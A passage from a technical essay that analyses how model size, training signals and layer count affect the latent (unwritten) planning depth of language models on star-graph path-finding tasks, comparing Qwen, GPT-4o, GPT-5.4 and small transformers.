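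The slower rate depends heavily on the comparison between the small transformer and Qwen 2.5-7B, which both stop at depth three. Qwen 2.5-7B has about 4,400 times as many parameters, but it trained on one 5,000th as many puzzles (10,000 rather than 50 million, counting repeats). Either pretraining or size may account for most of the reduction in training puzzles. The results can't separate the two because every large model in the study was also pretrained. Training a 7-billion-parameter network on star graphs from random weights would separate them.

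The larger the fine-tuned model, the fewer graphs it was trained on. If training on more graphs helps at all, the effect of size on depth is larger than the table shows.

### The closest comparisons

The four fine-tuned Qwen models form a small grid of two sizes and two generations:

| | 7 or 8 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 | 4 | 5 |

A fourfold increase in parameters added one step of latent reasoning depth, and so did a new model generation at roughly the same size.

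The Qwen 2.5 row is the best evidence that model size increases depth. All five runs of the larger model succeeded at m = 4 and none of the smaller model's did, which would rarely happen by chance. The larger model also trained on only a fifth as many graphs, so the difference in training data can't explain the result. The Qwen 3 row is weaker evidence because the larger model's extra step is based on only two successful runs out of five.

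The left-hand column is the best evidence that model generation matters. Both models trained on 10,000 graphs, and at m = 4 Qwen 3-8B succeeded four times out of five while Qwen 2.5-7B never did. If both had the same chance of success, all four successes would fall to Qwen 3-8B about once in 42 times. The models are too close in size for a large increase in parameters to explain the difference, but Alibaba also changed the pretraining data and parts of the architecture between the two generations, and any of these changes could have contributed.

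Prompting involves no task training, so models can be compared without equalising it. With the same three-example prompt and the same number of test puzzles, Qwen 3-8B reaches depth three and Qwen 3-32B reaches depth four. Average skill rises from 0.22 to 0.50 at m = 3, and from −0.05 to 0.15 at m = 4. Some of this gain may come from the larger model learning the task better from the examples, which would help at every depth. The difference between model generations nearly disappears with prompting. Qwen 2.5-32B and Qwen 3-32B have skills of 0.47 and 0.50 at m = 3, and 0.13 and 0.15 at m = 4.

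Studies of other kinds of planning also find that size helps within a model family. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) looked in models' activations for signs of the structure and content of the upcoming response. Larger models showed stronger signs within each of four families, spanning 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, but this pattern did not hold across families. Hanna and Ameisen found the beginnings of a planning mechanism in Qwen-3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters that did worse on the task itself. This suggests that the mechanism develops gradually with size rather than appearing suddenly.

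Scale improves some planning abilities more than others, though. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) distinguishes what it calls operational ability from structural enumeration in Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Scale mainly improved operational ability. Structural enumeration remained a bottleneck, and strength in one ability didn't make up for weakness in the other. Gemma and Granite models showed the same pattern. The benchmark doesn't measure latent depth, but the result is a good reason not to treat a rising planning score as evidence of a longer chain of steps.

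### From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4

The largest gain under a fixed test is between the two OpenAI models. With the same prompt and three examples, and 100 test puzzles per setting, GPT-4o passes up to depth four and GPT-5.4 up to depth seven. The versions tested are 19 months apart.

OpenAI hasn't published the size of either model, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-5.4 is larger, or by how much. *Introducing GPT-5.4* describes the model as combining OpenAI's recent advances in reasoning, coding and agent work, including the coding abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex. Training in any of these areas could have given the model practice at following chains of references. For example, tracing a variable through a program is much like tracing a branch.

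GPT-5.4 may also have more room for serial computation. *What Is a Looped Transformer?*, an online guide, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the computational depth of the company's current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Backtracking takes three lookups at depth four and six at depth seven, so a doubling of computational depth could be just enough to account for the gain from four to seven.

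But the gain doesn't require a deeper network. After fine-tuning on five-step graphs, GPT-4o beat chance at depth eight, so its layers could already execute a strategy to a greater depth than GPT-5.4 reached with prompting, at least on some puzzles. Better training on the same architecture could in principle have produced the whole improvement from depth four to depth seven.

### How the measure changes the answer

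At m = 5, average few-shot skill rises from 0.07 for GPT-4o to 0.82 for GPT-5.4, which looks like a new ability. At m = 3, it rises only from 0.93 to 0.99. The same two models can therefore look close together or far apart in a test at a single depth, depending on the depth chosen.

A better summary is the depth at which average skill falls to 0.5. If skill is above 0.5 at depth m and below it at m + 1, a straight line between the two points gives

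half-skill depth = m + (skill at m − 0.5) / (skill at m − skill at m + 1)

For GPT-4o with examples, skill is 0.93 at m = 3 and 0.44 at m = 4, so linear interpolation gives a half-skill depth of about 3.9. GPT-5.4's skill is still 0.63 at m = 6, so its half-skill depth is above 6. Its skill fell by 0.19 between m = 5 and m = 6, and at that rate it would reach 0.5 at about m = 6.7. Because GPT-5.4 passed at depth seven and failed at depth eight, its half-skill depth is between about 6.2 and 7.4, provided that skill doesn't rise with depth.

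| Model | Solved examples | Skill at m = 5 | Half-skill depth | Pass-or-fail limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 3 | 0.02 | Below 3 | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 3 | 0.00 | 3.0 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 0.07 | 3.9 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 0.82 | 6.7 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0.01 | 3.4 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0.46 | 4.9 | 5 |

For the two OpenAI models with examples, the half-skill depth and the pass-or-fail limit both show a gain of about three steps. The two measures give different results for the other models. The pass-or-fail rule gives Qwen 2.5-32B, Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o the same limit of four, although GPT-4o's half-skill depth is almost a full step greater than either Qwen model's. The Qwen models passed at m = 4 with skills of 0.20 or less. Detecting skills that low takes more than 100 puzzles, but 2,048 are enough.

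The small test also affects the size of the OpenAI gain. On two-branch graphs with m = 5, GPT-4o solved 62 of 100 puzzles with examples, too few to pass. The same rate over 2,048 puzzles would pass easily. If GPT-4o kept up that rate, its limit would be five and the gain to GPT-5.4 would be two steps, or more if a larger test also raised GPT-5.4's limit.

The gain is smaller when we require more reliability. Skill falls to 0.9 at a depth of about 3.1 for GPT-4o and 4.6 for GPT-5.4, an improvement of one and a half steps. So GPT-5.4's advantage is mostly in solving some deep puzzles, and much less in solving deep puzzles reliably. The lenient measure is better for judging whether a model could ever plan six steps ahead in its activations, and the strict measure is better for judging whether it could do so reliably.

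Gains measured in steps also can't be compared directly with gains measured in other units. 凤凰网 reports a jump from 6-minute to 40-minute mathematics problems, a nearly sevenfold increase, while the half-skill depth here grows 1.7-fold, but there is not yet a way to convert minutes to steps.

### Did GPT-4o discover a strategy?

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on only 100 graphs per setting and describe the result as discovery. With two branches, each answer provides at most one bit, so the set provides at most 100 bits, which is very little to discover a strategy from. Training on the same graphs ten times adds no information. GPT-4o still reached a skill of 1.00 on two-branch graphs of depth five, while Qwen 2.5-32B received up to 2,000 bits on the same kind of graph and stayed at chance.

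It is much more likely that fine-tuning drew out and strengthened a procedure GPT-4o had from pretraining than that it taught the model a new one. This isn't proven, because a hundred bits could in principle single out one short program from an enormous number of candidates. But gradient training from scratch is far less efficient than that, and Xu and colleagues gave their small transformer 100,000 puzzles to learn depth three.

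The prompting tests also support this conclusion. None of the four models learned a depth more than one step beyond what it could already partly solve before fine-tuning. GPT-4o had a skill of 0.44 at m = 4 with examples, and it then learned m = 5. Qwen 3-32B could also partly solve m = 4 and learned m = 5, and Qwen 3-8B could partly solve m = 3 and learned m = 4. Qwen 2.5-32B could partly solve m = 4 but learned nothing deeper.

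This makes sense if fine-tuning needs a partly working procedure to build on. Feedback on the final answer gives almost no direction to a model with no working procedure. But a model with a weak one already gives the right neighbour slightly more probability than chance on some graphs, and training can increase that probability. Accuracy can miss this completely because it counts only the model's top choice. For pretrained models, then, the "discovery limit" may mostly measure the depth they had already reached in pretraining, plus one step.

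*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers a formal way to distinguish a model that already has the procedure from one that has to learn it. The method counts the bits needed to encode the training answers when the model predicts each answer before training on it, with worse predictions requiring more bits. Subtracting the bits needed under the finished model gives an estimate of how much the model learned from the data. The estimate should be small for a model that already has the procedure, because its predictions improve after a few examples, and larger for a model that has to learn it, because its predictions stay poor for much longer.

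Applying this to GPT-4o would be simple, because the fine-tuning used one graph at a time. On two-branch graphs, a model that guesses between the neighbours has a loss of one bit per graph. If the loss fell close to zero within the first ten or twenty graphs, the natural interpretation would be that fine-tuning elicited an ability GPT-4o already had. If it stayed at one bit through the whole first pass, GPT-4o would have had to learn more than the format and the goal. Xu and colleagues published no training curve for GPT-4o that would distinguish these cases.

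A second check is to fine-tune GPT-4o at m = 3, where it was already good, and test it at m = 5. If it does as well as the copy trained at m = 5, then that copy learned nothing specific to five steps from training on five-step graphs.

The pretraining explanation also fits results on other tasks. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) links models' ability to combine stored facts to what they saw in pretraining. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) pretrained its own models and tested them on a seven-sentence question. Three sentences gave people's birth years, three said that one person was born in the same year as another, and the last asked for a birth year, which takes two lookups to answer. No model reliably beat the one-in-three chance level, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text. Qwen 3-8B, which is about the same size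 but had far more pretraining, passes the star-graph test at m = 3, which also takes two lookups, with prompting alone. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but parameter count alone clearly doesn't determine whether a model can do two lookups.

### The case that scale alone does little

Xu and colleagues conclude that even massive scaling does little to improve latent planning. They give three main reasons: performance collapses abruptly as depth increases, prompted and fine-tuned models reach similar depths, and more data didn't raise the limit in the open models.

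The fine-tuned models do collapse, but a collapse within one model does not show how far the limit moves as models grow. A model family could collapse equally sharply at every size and still gain a step with each fourfold increase in size. When GPT-5.4 is prompted with examples, its skill declines gradually rather than collapsing.

Prompted and fine-tuned depths are similar, which supports using seven as an estimate of the depth GPT-5.4 could reach with training. If that is right, the trained limit rose from five in GPT-4o to seven or eight in GPT-5.4. That increase is at least as large as the whole gain from the small transformer to Qwen 3-32B, so progress between generations looks larger on this estimate. This still doesn't show that scale caused the increase.

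The argument from data has the least evidence behind it. The study trained each Qwen model on only one amount of data, so we can't compare runs to see how more graphs would affect the same model. Xu and colleagues leave the relationship between data and depth to future work. The closest comparison is between the Qwen 3 models, and it hardly counts against scale. The larger model got one step further with a fifth of the data, which suggests that its size made up for the missing data.

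*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* gives better support for their scepticism. It varied both the amount of data and the number of parameters, and models trained to predict several tokens ahead outperformed ordinary next-token models across a wide range of both. On the star graph, the next-token models failed and the multi-token models succeeded. The models had to write out the full path in training, so the Clever Hans cheat was available to them. But the result suggests that changing the training signal can achieve what extra data and parameters don't.

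The evidence supports a weaker conclusion than Xu and colleagues draw. Scaling has not removed the limit in any model they tested, but larger models probably have a higher one.

### Removing a limit and raising it

Scaling would remove the limit if, beyond some size, deeper graphs stopped being harder. This happens when a model writes the path out backwards, because each extra edge requires one more token but no more layers. None of the results for latent reasoning show this pattern. Every model that Xu and colleagues tested got worse as the path grew. As paths get longer, an ordinary transformer that follows edges one at a time must eventually need more layers than it has, and adding parameters can only increase the path length at which this happens.

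The practical effect of scaling therefore depends on how fast the limit rises, and the two rates from the start of this section differ greatly. If each extra step takes a 4.6-fold increase in parameters, as in the Qwen 2.5 pair, then starting from Qwen 3-32B at depth five, depth six would take about 150 billion parameters, depth seven about 670 billion, and depth eight about 3 trillion. If each step takes a 140-fold increase, depth six alone would take about 4.5 trillion. Within the range of sizes that developers might build, the limit would keep rising at the faster rate but would be nearly fixed at the slower one.

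Neither extrapolation is very reliable, because each is based on only two models. They also don't account for changes in training, which seem to have added a step of latent reasoning between Qwen 2.5-7B and Qwen 3-8B, though the two models are almost the same size.

### A cleaner scaling test

The Qwen 3 family would be good for measuring how fast depth grows with model size. Its dense models come in six sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, a 53-fold range. Depth would increase by about 2.6 steps across that range at the faster rate and about 0.8 at the slower one, so even a modest experiment should be enough to distinguish the two.

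Models of every size should train on the same 10,000 graphs at each depth, with the same batch size and number of passes. Only the learning rate should vary, because the best value often changes with model size. The experimenter can tune it at m = 3 before the main runs. It would be sensible to fix the number of branches at five, which gives too many edge orders to memorise and means guessing succeeds only a fifth of the time. Using a single branch factor also leaves more compute for repeated runs.

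Repeating each run with different random seeds matters most, because a model that can learn the task may still fail in a small number of runs. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used five seeds for each method in its star-graph experiments, with a fixed set of 200,000 examples. A model that learns half the time has about a 1 in 32 chance of failing all five runs, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing all ten if ten seeds are used. Testing six sizes at five depths with ten seeds takes 300 runs of about 310 updates each, or fewer runs if the experimenter stops at the first depth where all ten fail.

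The experiment should then test each trained model, whatever its size, on 2,048 new puzzles. The main result would be the share of runs that succeed at each depth, which gives the depth at which half of them succeed. Unlike the greatest depth reached by any single run, that depth doesn't automatically increase with more runs.

Two more experiments would separate the effect of model size from the effects of fine-tuning data and pretraining. Repeating the 8- and 32-billion-parameter runs with 2,000 and 50,000 graphs would show whether the amount of data changes the depth limit. The smaller set would also match what Xu and colleagues used for their 32-billion-parameter models. Prompting all six models before any fine-tuning, with the same examples and test puzzles, would show what each could already do. If the limit after fine-tuning were always one step higher than the limit with prompting,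 larger size would be improving the ability that models gain in pretraining, and fine-tuning would only be revealing it.

The Qwen 3 models would still differ in layers and width as well as in total parameters, and the rate measured in one family may not hold for another. Testing a second family with a similar range of sizes would be more informative than adding a seventh Qwen model.

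## Teaching the strategy instead of enlarging the model

Changing the training signal can add more latent depth than enlarging the model. The 1.6-million-parameter transformer stopped at depth three when it learned from final answers alone, but it reached depth six on two-branch graphs after Xu and colleagues taught it the strategy through written steps. Other small networks trained on problems of mixed depth have learned to search 20 steps ahead.

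### Why half a procedure earns nothing

In the earlier three-branch puzzle, the correct branch is 5 – 4 – 8 – 1 – 11. A model that has learned only two of the three lookups stops at 8 instead of reaching 4.

Answering 8 gives a higher loss than guessing. Guessing evenly among the start's three neighbours gives a loss of ln 3, or 1.10. A model that puts 90% on node 8 and divides the rest evenly among the neighbours gives the right answer a probability of 3.3%, for a loss of 3.40. Training therefore pushes the model away from answering from its partial trace and towards guessing. The model could still do the two lookups internally and ignore the result, but then the loss would not reward keeping them or adding a third.

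### The parity argument

*The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) proves that once a model has perfected the Clever Hans cheat, learning to find the path is at least as hard as learning parity, the task of determining whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or odd number of 1s. Parity is notoriously hard to learn with gradient-based training. Flipping any single bit changes the answer, so reading all the bits but one gives a model no information about it.

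The proof turns a string of bits into a star graph with two branches. It labels the start 0 and its neighbours 1 and −1. At each level i, if the next bit is 0, i connects to i + 1 and −i to −(i + 1). If it is 1, the branches swap sides, so i connects to −(i + 1) and −i to i + 1. The target is the positive node at the last level.

For the bits 1, 0, 1, the path back from the target is 4, −3, −2, 1, 0. It swaps sides twice, so it comes back to 1. An odd number of swaps would have led to −1. Anyone who can name the first node on the path therefore knows the parity of the string. (A graph of depth m encodes m − 1 bits. The proof describes one more bit than its construction uses, which doesn't affect the argument.)

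The argument assumes that the later nodes on the path provide no useful training signal. When a model trains on the whole path, this is true only after it has fully learned the cheat. When it trains on the first node alone, as in Xu and colleagues' experiments, it has no later nodes to learn from, so the assumption holds from the start.

The argument also assumes that parity is hard to learn. Hu and colleagues cite experiments with long strings, as well as a conjecture that the examples and computation required grow exponentially with the number of bits. This evidence doesn't explain a limit at depth three, because a graph of depth four encodes only three bits, and a model could memorise the answers to all eight possible strings.

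The graphs in the proof also differ from the puzzles in that their labels show which edges swap sides, so a model could count the swaps without following a path. The puzzles' random labels rule this out. They also make the training data more varied, and a model might learn a general path-following procedure from such data that it would never find from parity examples alone. The theorem makes it plausible that models learn deep searches poorly from final answers, but it doesn't establish the depth at which this becomes a problem.

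Models can also learn parity in some settings. Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, fine-tuned a Qwen 2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to track a two-state object, such as a coin, through a series of flips. One version gave only the final state. The training problems had up to 10, 20 or 40 operations, with lengths evenly mixed, and the researchers trained every version to 100% accuracy within that range. On longer problems, with up to 100 operations, the answer-only version scored between 55% and 60%, barely above chance. It had learned to compute parity at the training lengths, but had not learned a procedure that works for all lengths.

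### Mixing shallow and deep searches

Saparov and colleagues showed that a small transformer can search deeper when its training problems vary in depth. In each problem, the model must output the next node on a path from a start to a goal in a graph with one-way edges. They measure difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps the model must search from the start to find the goal. In a star graph, lookahead equals the depth m.

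They designed the graphs to rule out shortcuts:

1. Choose a lookahead L and build a chain of L edges from the start to the goal.
2. Attach one or more other chains to the start, each L or L + 1 edges long, so that a wrong turn doesn't reach a dead end early.
3. Usually, add a chain that leads into the start. Otherwise the start would always be the one node with no incoming edges.
4. Add extra nodes with up to three parents and three children each, favouring connections to nodes that already have many. This stops the model from using the number of connections as a clue.
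5. Relabel all the nodes at random.

The main model had six layers with one attention head each, and no causal mask, so every position could attend to the whole graph. It trained on 883 million newly generated examples with up to 41 nodes and an even mix of lookaheads up to 20. It was nearly perfect on new graphs at every lookahead.

Training on a mixture of lookaheads helps because a partly working procedure can solve some of the problems. A model that can search one step ahead gets the easiest graphs right. If lookaheads are spread evenly from 1 to 20, extending the search by one more step lets the model solve another 5% of the training problems.

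Shallow problems help a model start learning, but it also needs plenty of deep ones to continue. Saparov and colleagues also trained a model on ordinary random graphs, where large lookaheads are exponentially rarer than small ones. Its accuracy was low even at a lookahead of five, although its training data included graphs with that lookahead.

A model trained on lookaheads up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing deeper. So training on a mixture doesn't guarantee that a model learns a procedure that works at every depth.

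### The procedure inside the trained models

To find out what the models had learned, Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention weights and checked which changes affected the answer. They then altered node labels and positions in the input to see what information each important attention operation used. This let them reconstruct the computation for 2,000 test graphs, 100 at each lookahead.

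They found that each node's position stores a set of nodes that can be reached from that node, or a set of nodes that can reach it. At each layer, a position can merge its set with that of a node at the edge of the set, which can double the range of the search. This path-merging procedure accounted for almost all the examples in the trained models, and the same analysis didn't find it in an untrained network.

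In one model, the merging clearly ran backwards from the goal. Along the correct path, nodes copied information from one step back in the first two layers, from two steps back in the third and from four steps back in the fourth. The pattern was less consistent in the model trained on lookaheads up to 12, where some layers appeared to search backwards and others forwards.

A lookahead of 20 therefore takes only five rounds of doubling, not 20 serial steps, and the network had six layers. The models didn't always merge the largest sets available, because they had more layers than they needed and training never required it. Saparov and colleagues think this is why the model trained on lookaheads up to 12 failed beyond 14.

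### Larger graphs and larger models

Even with mixed depths, learning gets harder as graphs grow. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models of a fixed width on graphs of increasing maximum size, using 14 random seeds and 236 million examples for each size. The share of runs that learned the training problems fell almost to zero on the largest graphs.

They then fixed the maximum size at 31 nodes and made the models wider, with four seeds for each width. Larger models reached the first plateau in the loss sooner, but a model's size had no clear relationship to how much training it needed to get past the plateau and solve the task. They found the same with GPT-style models that had a causal mask.

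Saparov and colleagues conclude that increasing scale won't produce robust search abilities. Their experiment supports only the narrower claim that extra width doesn't reliably speed up learning on graphs of one moderate size. They didn't test wider models on the larger graphs where the narrow ones failed. Longer training might also have fixed some of those failures, since the main model saw nearly four times as many examples. They acknowledge that *much* larger models might behave differently.

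### Which difference accounts for the failures at fixed depth?

Xu and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and those of Saparov and colleagues to the mixture of depths. This is probably the main reason, but the two experiments also differ in the amount of fresh data and in the causal mask.

More data isn't enough by itself. In the 2025 follow-up to the path-star study, Frydenlund trained eight-layer causal models on 100 million newly generated puzzles, all the same size within a run. That is a thousand times as many distinct puzzles as Xu and colleagues' small transformer saw. The models still couldn't learn two-branch graphs of depth four, which have only nine nodes. They trained on the full path, so the cheat was available, but Frydenlund's earlier experiments had also failed at this depth when models trained on the first node alone.

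The causal mask accounts for some of the difficulty. Frydenlund tried a version that listed each branch's edges in order from the start outwards, but with edges from other branches in between. The model could no longer find the answer by counting back a fixed number of tokens, yet it could now learn the task.

A direct test would be to retrain Xu and colleagues' small transformer on the same 100,000 puzzles, split evenly between depths two and six. If it learned depth six, the mixture of depths alone would explain the difference. If it still stopped at depth three, the mask or the amount of data would matter more than they suggest.

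### Other ways to reward part of the path

A single puzzle can also contain easier problems. In the original example, the correct branch is 5 – 4 – 8 – 1 and the target is 1. In ordinary training on the whole path, a model predicting the 8 is given the 4 before it, so it needs only the cheat. If training hides the 4, the model has to work back from the target, which takes one lookup. Predicting the 4 takes two lookups, so learning the easier prediction teaches the model part of the procedure it needs for the harder one.

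Frydenlund found that hiding some of the earlier nodes, or replacing them with random ones, made the task learnable for causal models. Training the model to rank all the remaining nodes on the path, nearest first, also worked, and did better than asking for the same nodes in no particular order. Masking still worked less well as the branches became longer or more numerous.

Hu and colleagues changed the training objective instead. Their Belief State Transformer has a second encoder that processes the end of the sequence backwards, and the model learns to predict both the token after a prefix and the token before a suffix. At test time, the backward encoder receives no input, so it can't help with the search.

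The model solved two-branch graphs with 20 nodes on each path, a depth of 19. Its forward encoder has six layers, too few to do 18 lookups at one per layer, so it must have joined edges in parallel. An ordinary next-token model with the same kind of forward encoder and training data did no better than chance. Removing either the backward encoder or the previous-token objective also reduced the new model to chance. The forward network had the capacity for these graphs, but next-token training alone didn't produce the solution.

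More layers can help once the training signal is good enough. In the original path-star experiments, Frydenlund tried models without a causal mask that learned to fill in hidden parts of the path. Some runs also included the same graph several times with different targets, to show the model that the answer depends on the target. These are the shares of runs that solved fully shuffled graphs of depth four:

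| Model | Same graph, different targets | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, 6 layers | No | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Causal, 6 layers | Yes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Causal, more layers | Yes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No mask, 6 layers | No | 36% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No mask, 6 layers | Yes | 100% | 45% | 18% | 9% |
| No mask, more layers | No | 100% | 55% | 73% | 18% |
| No mask, more layers | Yes | 100% | 100% | 91% | 100% |

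(Each figure comes from 11 runs.)

The six-layer model without a mask sometimes succeeded, so it had enough layers to represent a solution. Adding layers made that solution easier to find. Extra layers didn't help the causal models, which learned from ordinary next-token prediction, or Xu and colleagues' small transformer. Whether enlarging a model helps may therefore depend on how it is trained, and an experiment that uses only final-answer supervision could make scale look less useful than it is.

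### Writing the steps out

Xu and colleagues also trained their models to write the path backwards from the target, as Bachmann and Nagarajan had done. For the original example, the model writes "1 8 4", and the last number is the answer. The model gets feedback on every number during training.

All four Qwen models learned this within about 20 updates at every depth tested, including m = 20, with an average skill of at least 0.99. At the batch sizes given earlier, 20 updates cover about 640 graphs for the smaller models and 160 for the larger ones. Qwen 2.5-7B had failed to learn depth four from 10,000 graphs when it had to answer directly.

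The small transformer also solved most graphs, but it failed completely on three of the 25 combinations of depth and branch count. Bad luck in training explains these failures better than the capacity limit Xu and colleagues see in them, because the model failed with ten branches of depth four (41 nodes) but succeeded with ten branches of depth six (61 nodes).

The same model also solved graphs with ten branches of depth three, which no version of it had managed without written steps. The earlier failure therefore wasn't because the graph was too large for the network to read.

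Written steps both teach the strategy and reduce the latent work to one lookup per token, so this experiment can't separate the two effects. Xu and colleagues take the success at depth 20 as evidence that discovering the strategy is the main bottleneck, but the result shows only that the models can easily learn backtracking. It doesn't show that they could carry out 19 lookups in one forward pass.

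Writing out the steps doesn't make every search easy, either. Saparov and colleagues trained models to write out a depth-first search, which follows one route until it fails and then returns to try another. The models still had more trouble as graphs grew. Larger models learned from fewer examples, but they had no advantage after accounting for the extra computation they used. Tracing back along a star graph is easier because each node leads to only one new node, so the model never has to choose a route or remember which ones it has tried.

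### Removing the written steps one at a time

Implicit chain-of-thought training comes closer to separating discovery from capacity. It begins with the full written path and removes one token at a time from the front:

| Stage | The model writes | Lookups before the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 8 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |

By the last stage, the model answers immediately and has to do all the lookups latently. The graph stays the same depth throughout, but each stage adds one latent lookup to a procedure that already works.

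Xu and colleagues applied this to the small transformer and measured its skill after the last stage:

| Depth | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.01 |
| m = 4 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.11 |
| m = 5 | 1.00 | 0.02 | −0.33 | 0.00 | −0.11 |
| m = 6 | 1.00 | −0.01 | −0.33 | −0.25 | −0.11 |
| m = 7 | −1.00 | −0.50 | −0.33 | −0.25 | −0.11 |

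The two-branch column is the study's best evidence that direct training did not use the network's full capacity. With the same architecture and the same number of puzzles, the limit rose from three to six. Memorisation can't explain the result, because a two-branch graph of depth six has 13 nodes and more than six billion possible labellings.

Xu and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to the small model's capacity, but two results in the table count against this. The model solved graphs with two branches of depth six but failed on graphs with three branches of depth four. Both kinds have 13 nodes and 12 edges, and tracing back takes only three lookups in the graphs it failed on, compared with five in the ones it solved. If capacity is the reason, the limit must be specific to handling a third branch.

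The lowest scores also suggest a problem with training. At m = 7, the models got essentially no answers right, although with two branches they could have been right half the time by naming either neighbour of the start. They had apparently not learned even to name a neighbour, perhaps because training broke down when a token was removed. Repeating the experiment with several seeds and a slower removal schedule would test that explanation, and a 16-layer version would show whether eight layers are too few for depth seven.

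Gradually removing the written steps during training doesn't reliably teach larger pretrained models to reason without them. Amos and colleagues tried it on small Qwen 2.5 models. On GSM8K, accuracy was 34.0%, compared with 34.1% for ordinary training on answers and 60.5% with written steps. Their result doesn't show whether the models had too few layers or had failed to internalise the steps.

### Intermediate results that fade in latent tokens

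CODI (Continuous Chain-of-Thought via Self-Distillation) keeps some intermediate positions but replaces their text with vectors. It trains one network as both teacher and student. The teacher writes out its steps. The student produces a fixed number of latent tokens and then the answer, while training pulls its activations just before the answer towards the teacher's. Each latent token gives the network another pass through its layers, so CODI isn't limited to a single forward pass.

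*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) examined whether such a model works through a problem in order. The main model had three layers and six latent tokens. It learned to start with a number and then, at each step, multiply by the next input, add 1 and keep the remainder after dividing by 50. Training included shorter problems as well as the longest ones.

On two-step problems, Liang and Pan could read the intermediate result from the latent tokens by applying the model's output layer to their activations. The intermediate result also affected the answer. When they replaced the first latent token's activations with those from a problem with a different intermediate result, the model switched to that problem's answer in 80% of cases. On three-step problems, both intermediate results usually appeared in the latent tokens.

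From four steps on, only the last one or two did, even in problems with 31 steps. The arithmetic may explain this, even if the model can hold more than three steps. Multiplying by 10 and taking the remainder after division by 50 gives 30 for both 3 and 8, so later steps can't depend on which of them came before. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 lose information in this way. The model can therefore often predict the answer from a rough summary of the early steps and the last few inputs.

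When Liang and Pan divided by a prime number such as 41, no multiplier lost information. Accuracy fell sharply, and even the last intermediate result was no longer visible. They found the same contrast in a task without arithmetic, where they could choose how many operations lost information.

Star graphs are more like the prime case. Paths traced back from two different nodes at the same distance from the start meet only at the start, so every part of the trace stays relevant. Keeping only the last few results in CODI's easier task therefore isn't evidence that a model could trace a deep branch.

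The student needed the teacher to learn what it did. Removing both the written-step training and the matching of activations eliminated the intermediate results, but removing only the matching did not. Liang and Pan also varied the number of latent tokens from 1 to 20 and the number of layers from two to seven, but no change reliably produced a longer chain of visible results. However, they ran those tests with a divisor of 50, where the model had little need for a longer chain. Repeating them with 41 would show whether the model lacked room for the computation or hadn't learned to use the room it had.

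## Adding serial computation with more layers or repeated layers

An ordinary transformer runs out of layers if a chain of lookups is long enough. Adding layers, or running the same layers more than once per token, can make longer chains possible. Neither change helps much if a model isn't using the layers it already has, and the star-graph results suggest that several models weren't.

### What a fixed number of layers allows

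Repeated doubling works on any graph, not just on a star. When each position merges sets of reachable nodes, as in Saparov and colleagues' trained models, its set can cover every node within 2ʳ edges after r rounds. A shortest path in a graph of n nodes has at most n − 1 edges, so about log₂ n rounds are enough to tell whether any two nodes are connected, or about ten rounds for a thousand nodes and twenty for a million. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford and colleagues prove that transformers can match this rate, solving connectivity with a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the graph's size.

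A network with a fixed number of layers therefore cannot handle graphs of every size, but this limit rules out very little at the sizes in these tests. The longest path in a star graph of depth seven runs from the end of one branch to the end of another and has 14 edges, which four rounds of doubling would cover. However, the proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

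How much extra layers help depends on the model's strategy. Doubling the layers doubles the length of the path a model can follow if it takes edges one at a time. If the model joins segments instead, doubling the number of rounds squares the path length, from 32 edges after five rounds to 1,024 after ten.

### How much of their depth models use

Opaque serial depth can be used to compare how much serial computation different networks can do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the count with a small network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer takes two operations in series, a multiplication and an activation function. The second takes four, because it must also add four numbers in pairs, which takes two more steps. The output takes three, for a total of nine.

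For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives an approximate formula:

serial depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the length of the vectors, S is the number of tokens in the text, and both logarithms are rounded up. With d = 4,096 and S = 131,072, each layer contributes 82 operations. Doubling d roughly quadruples the parameters in a layer but raises its contribution only to 86.

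Total parameters are an even poorer guide in mixture-of-experts models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' automatic calculator gave 4,096 operations for such a model with 91 billion parameters and 28 layers, compared with 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. (The first figure is for a much shorter text, but text length has only a small effect.)

Redwood's formula gives Xu and colleagues' small transformer about 400 operations on a short star-graph puzzle. The widest version has sixteen times as many parameters but fewer than 500 operations. The 32-layer version has about 1,600 operations but still failed at depth four.

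The original 400 were enough for depth six on two-branch graphs once the researchers taught the strategy by removing written steps. If that model traced back one edge at a time, it did five lookups in eight layers, or one per 1.6 layers. At the same rate, Qwen 3-32B could do 40 lookups in its 64 layers. Direct training reached only depth five, which takes four lookups.

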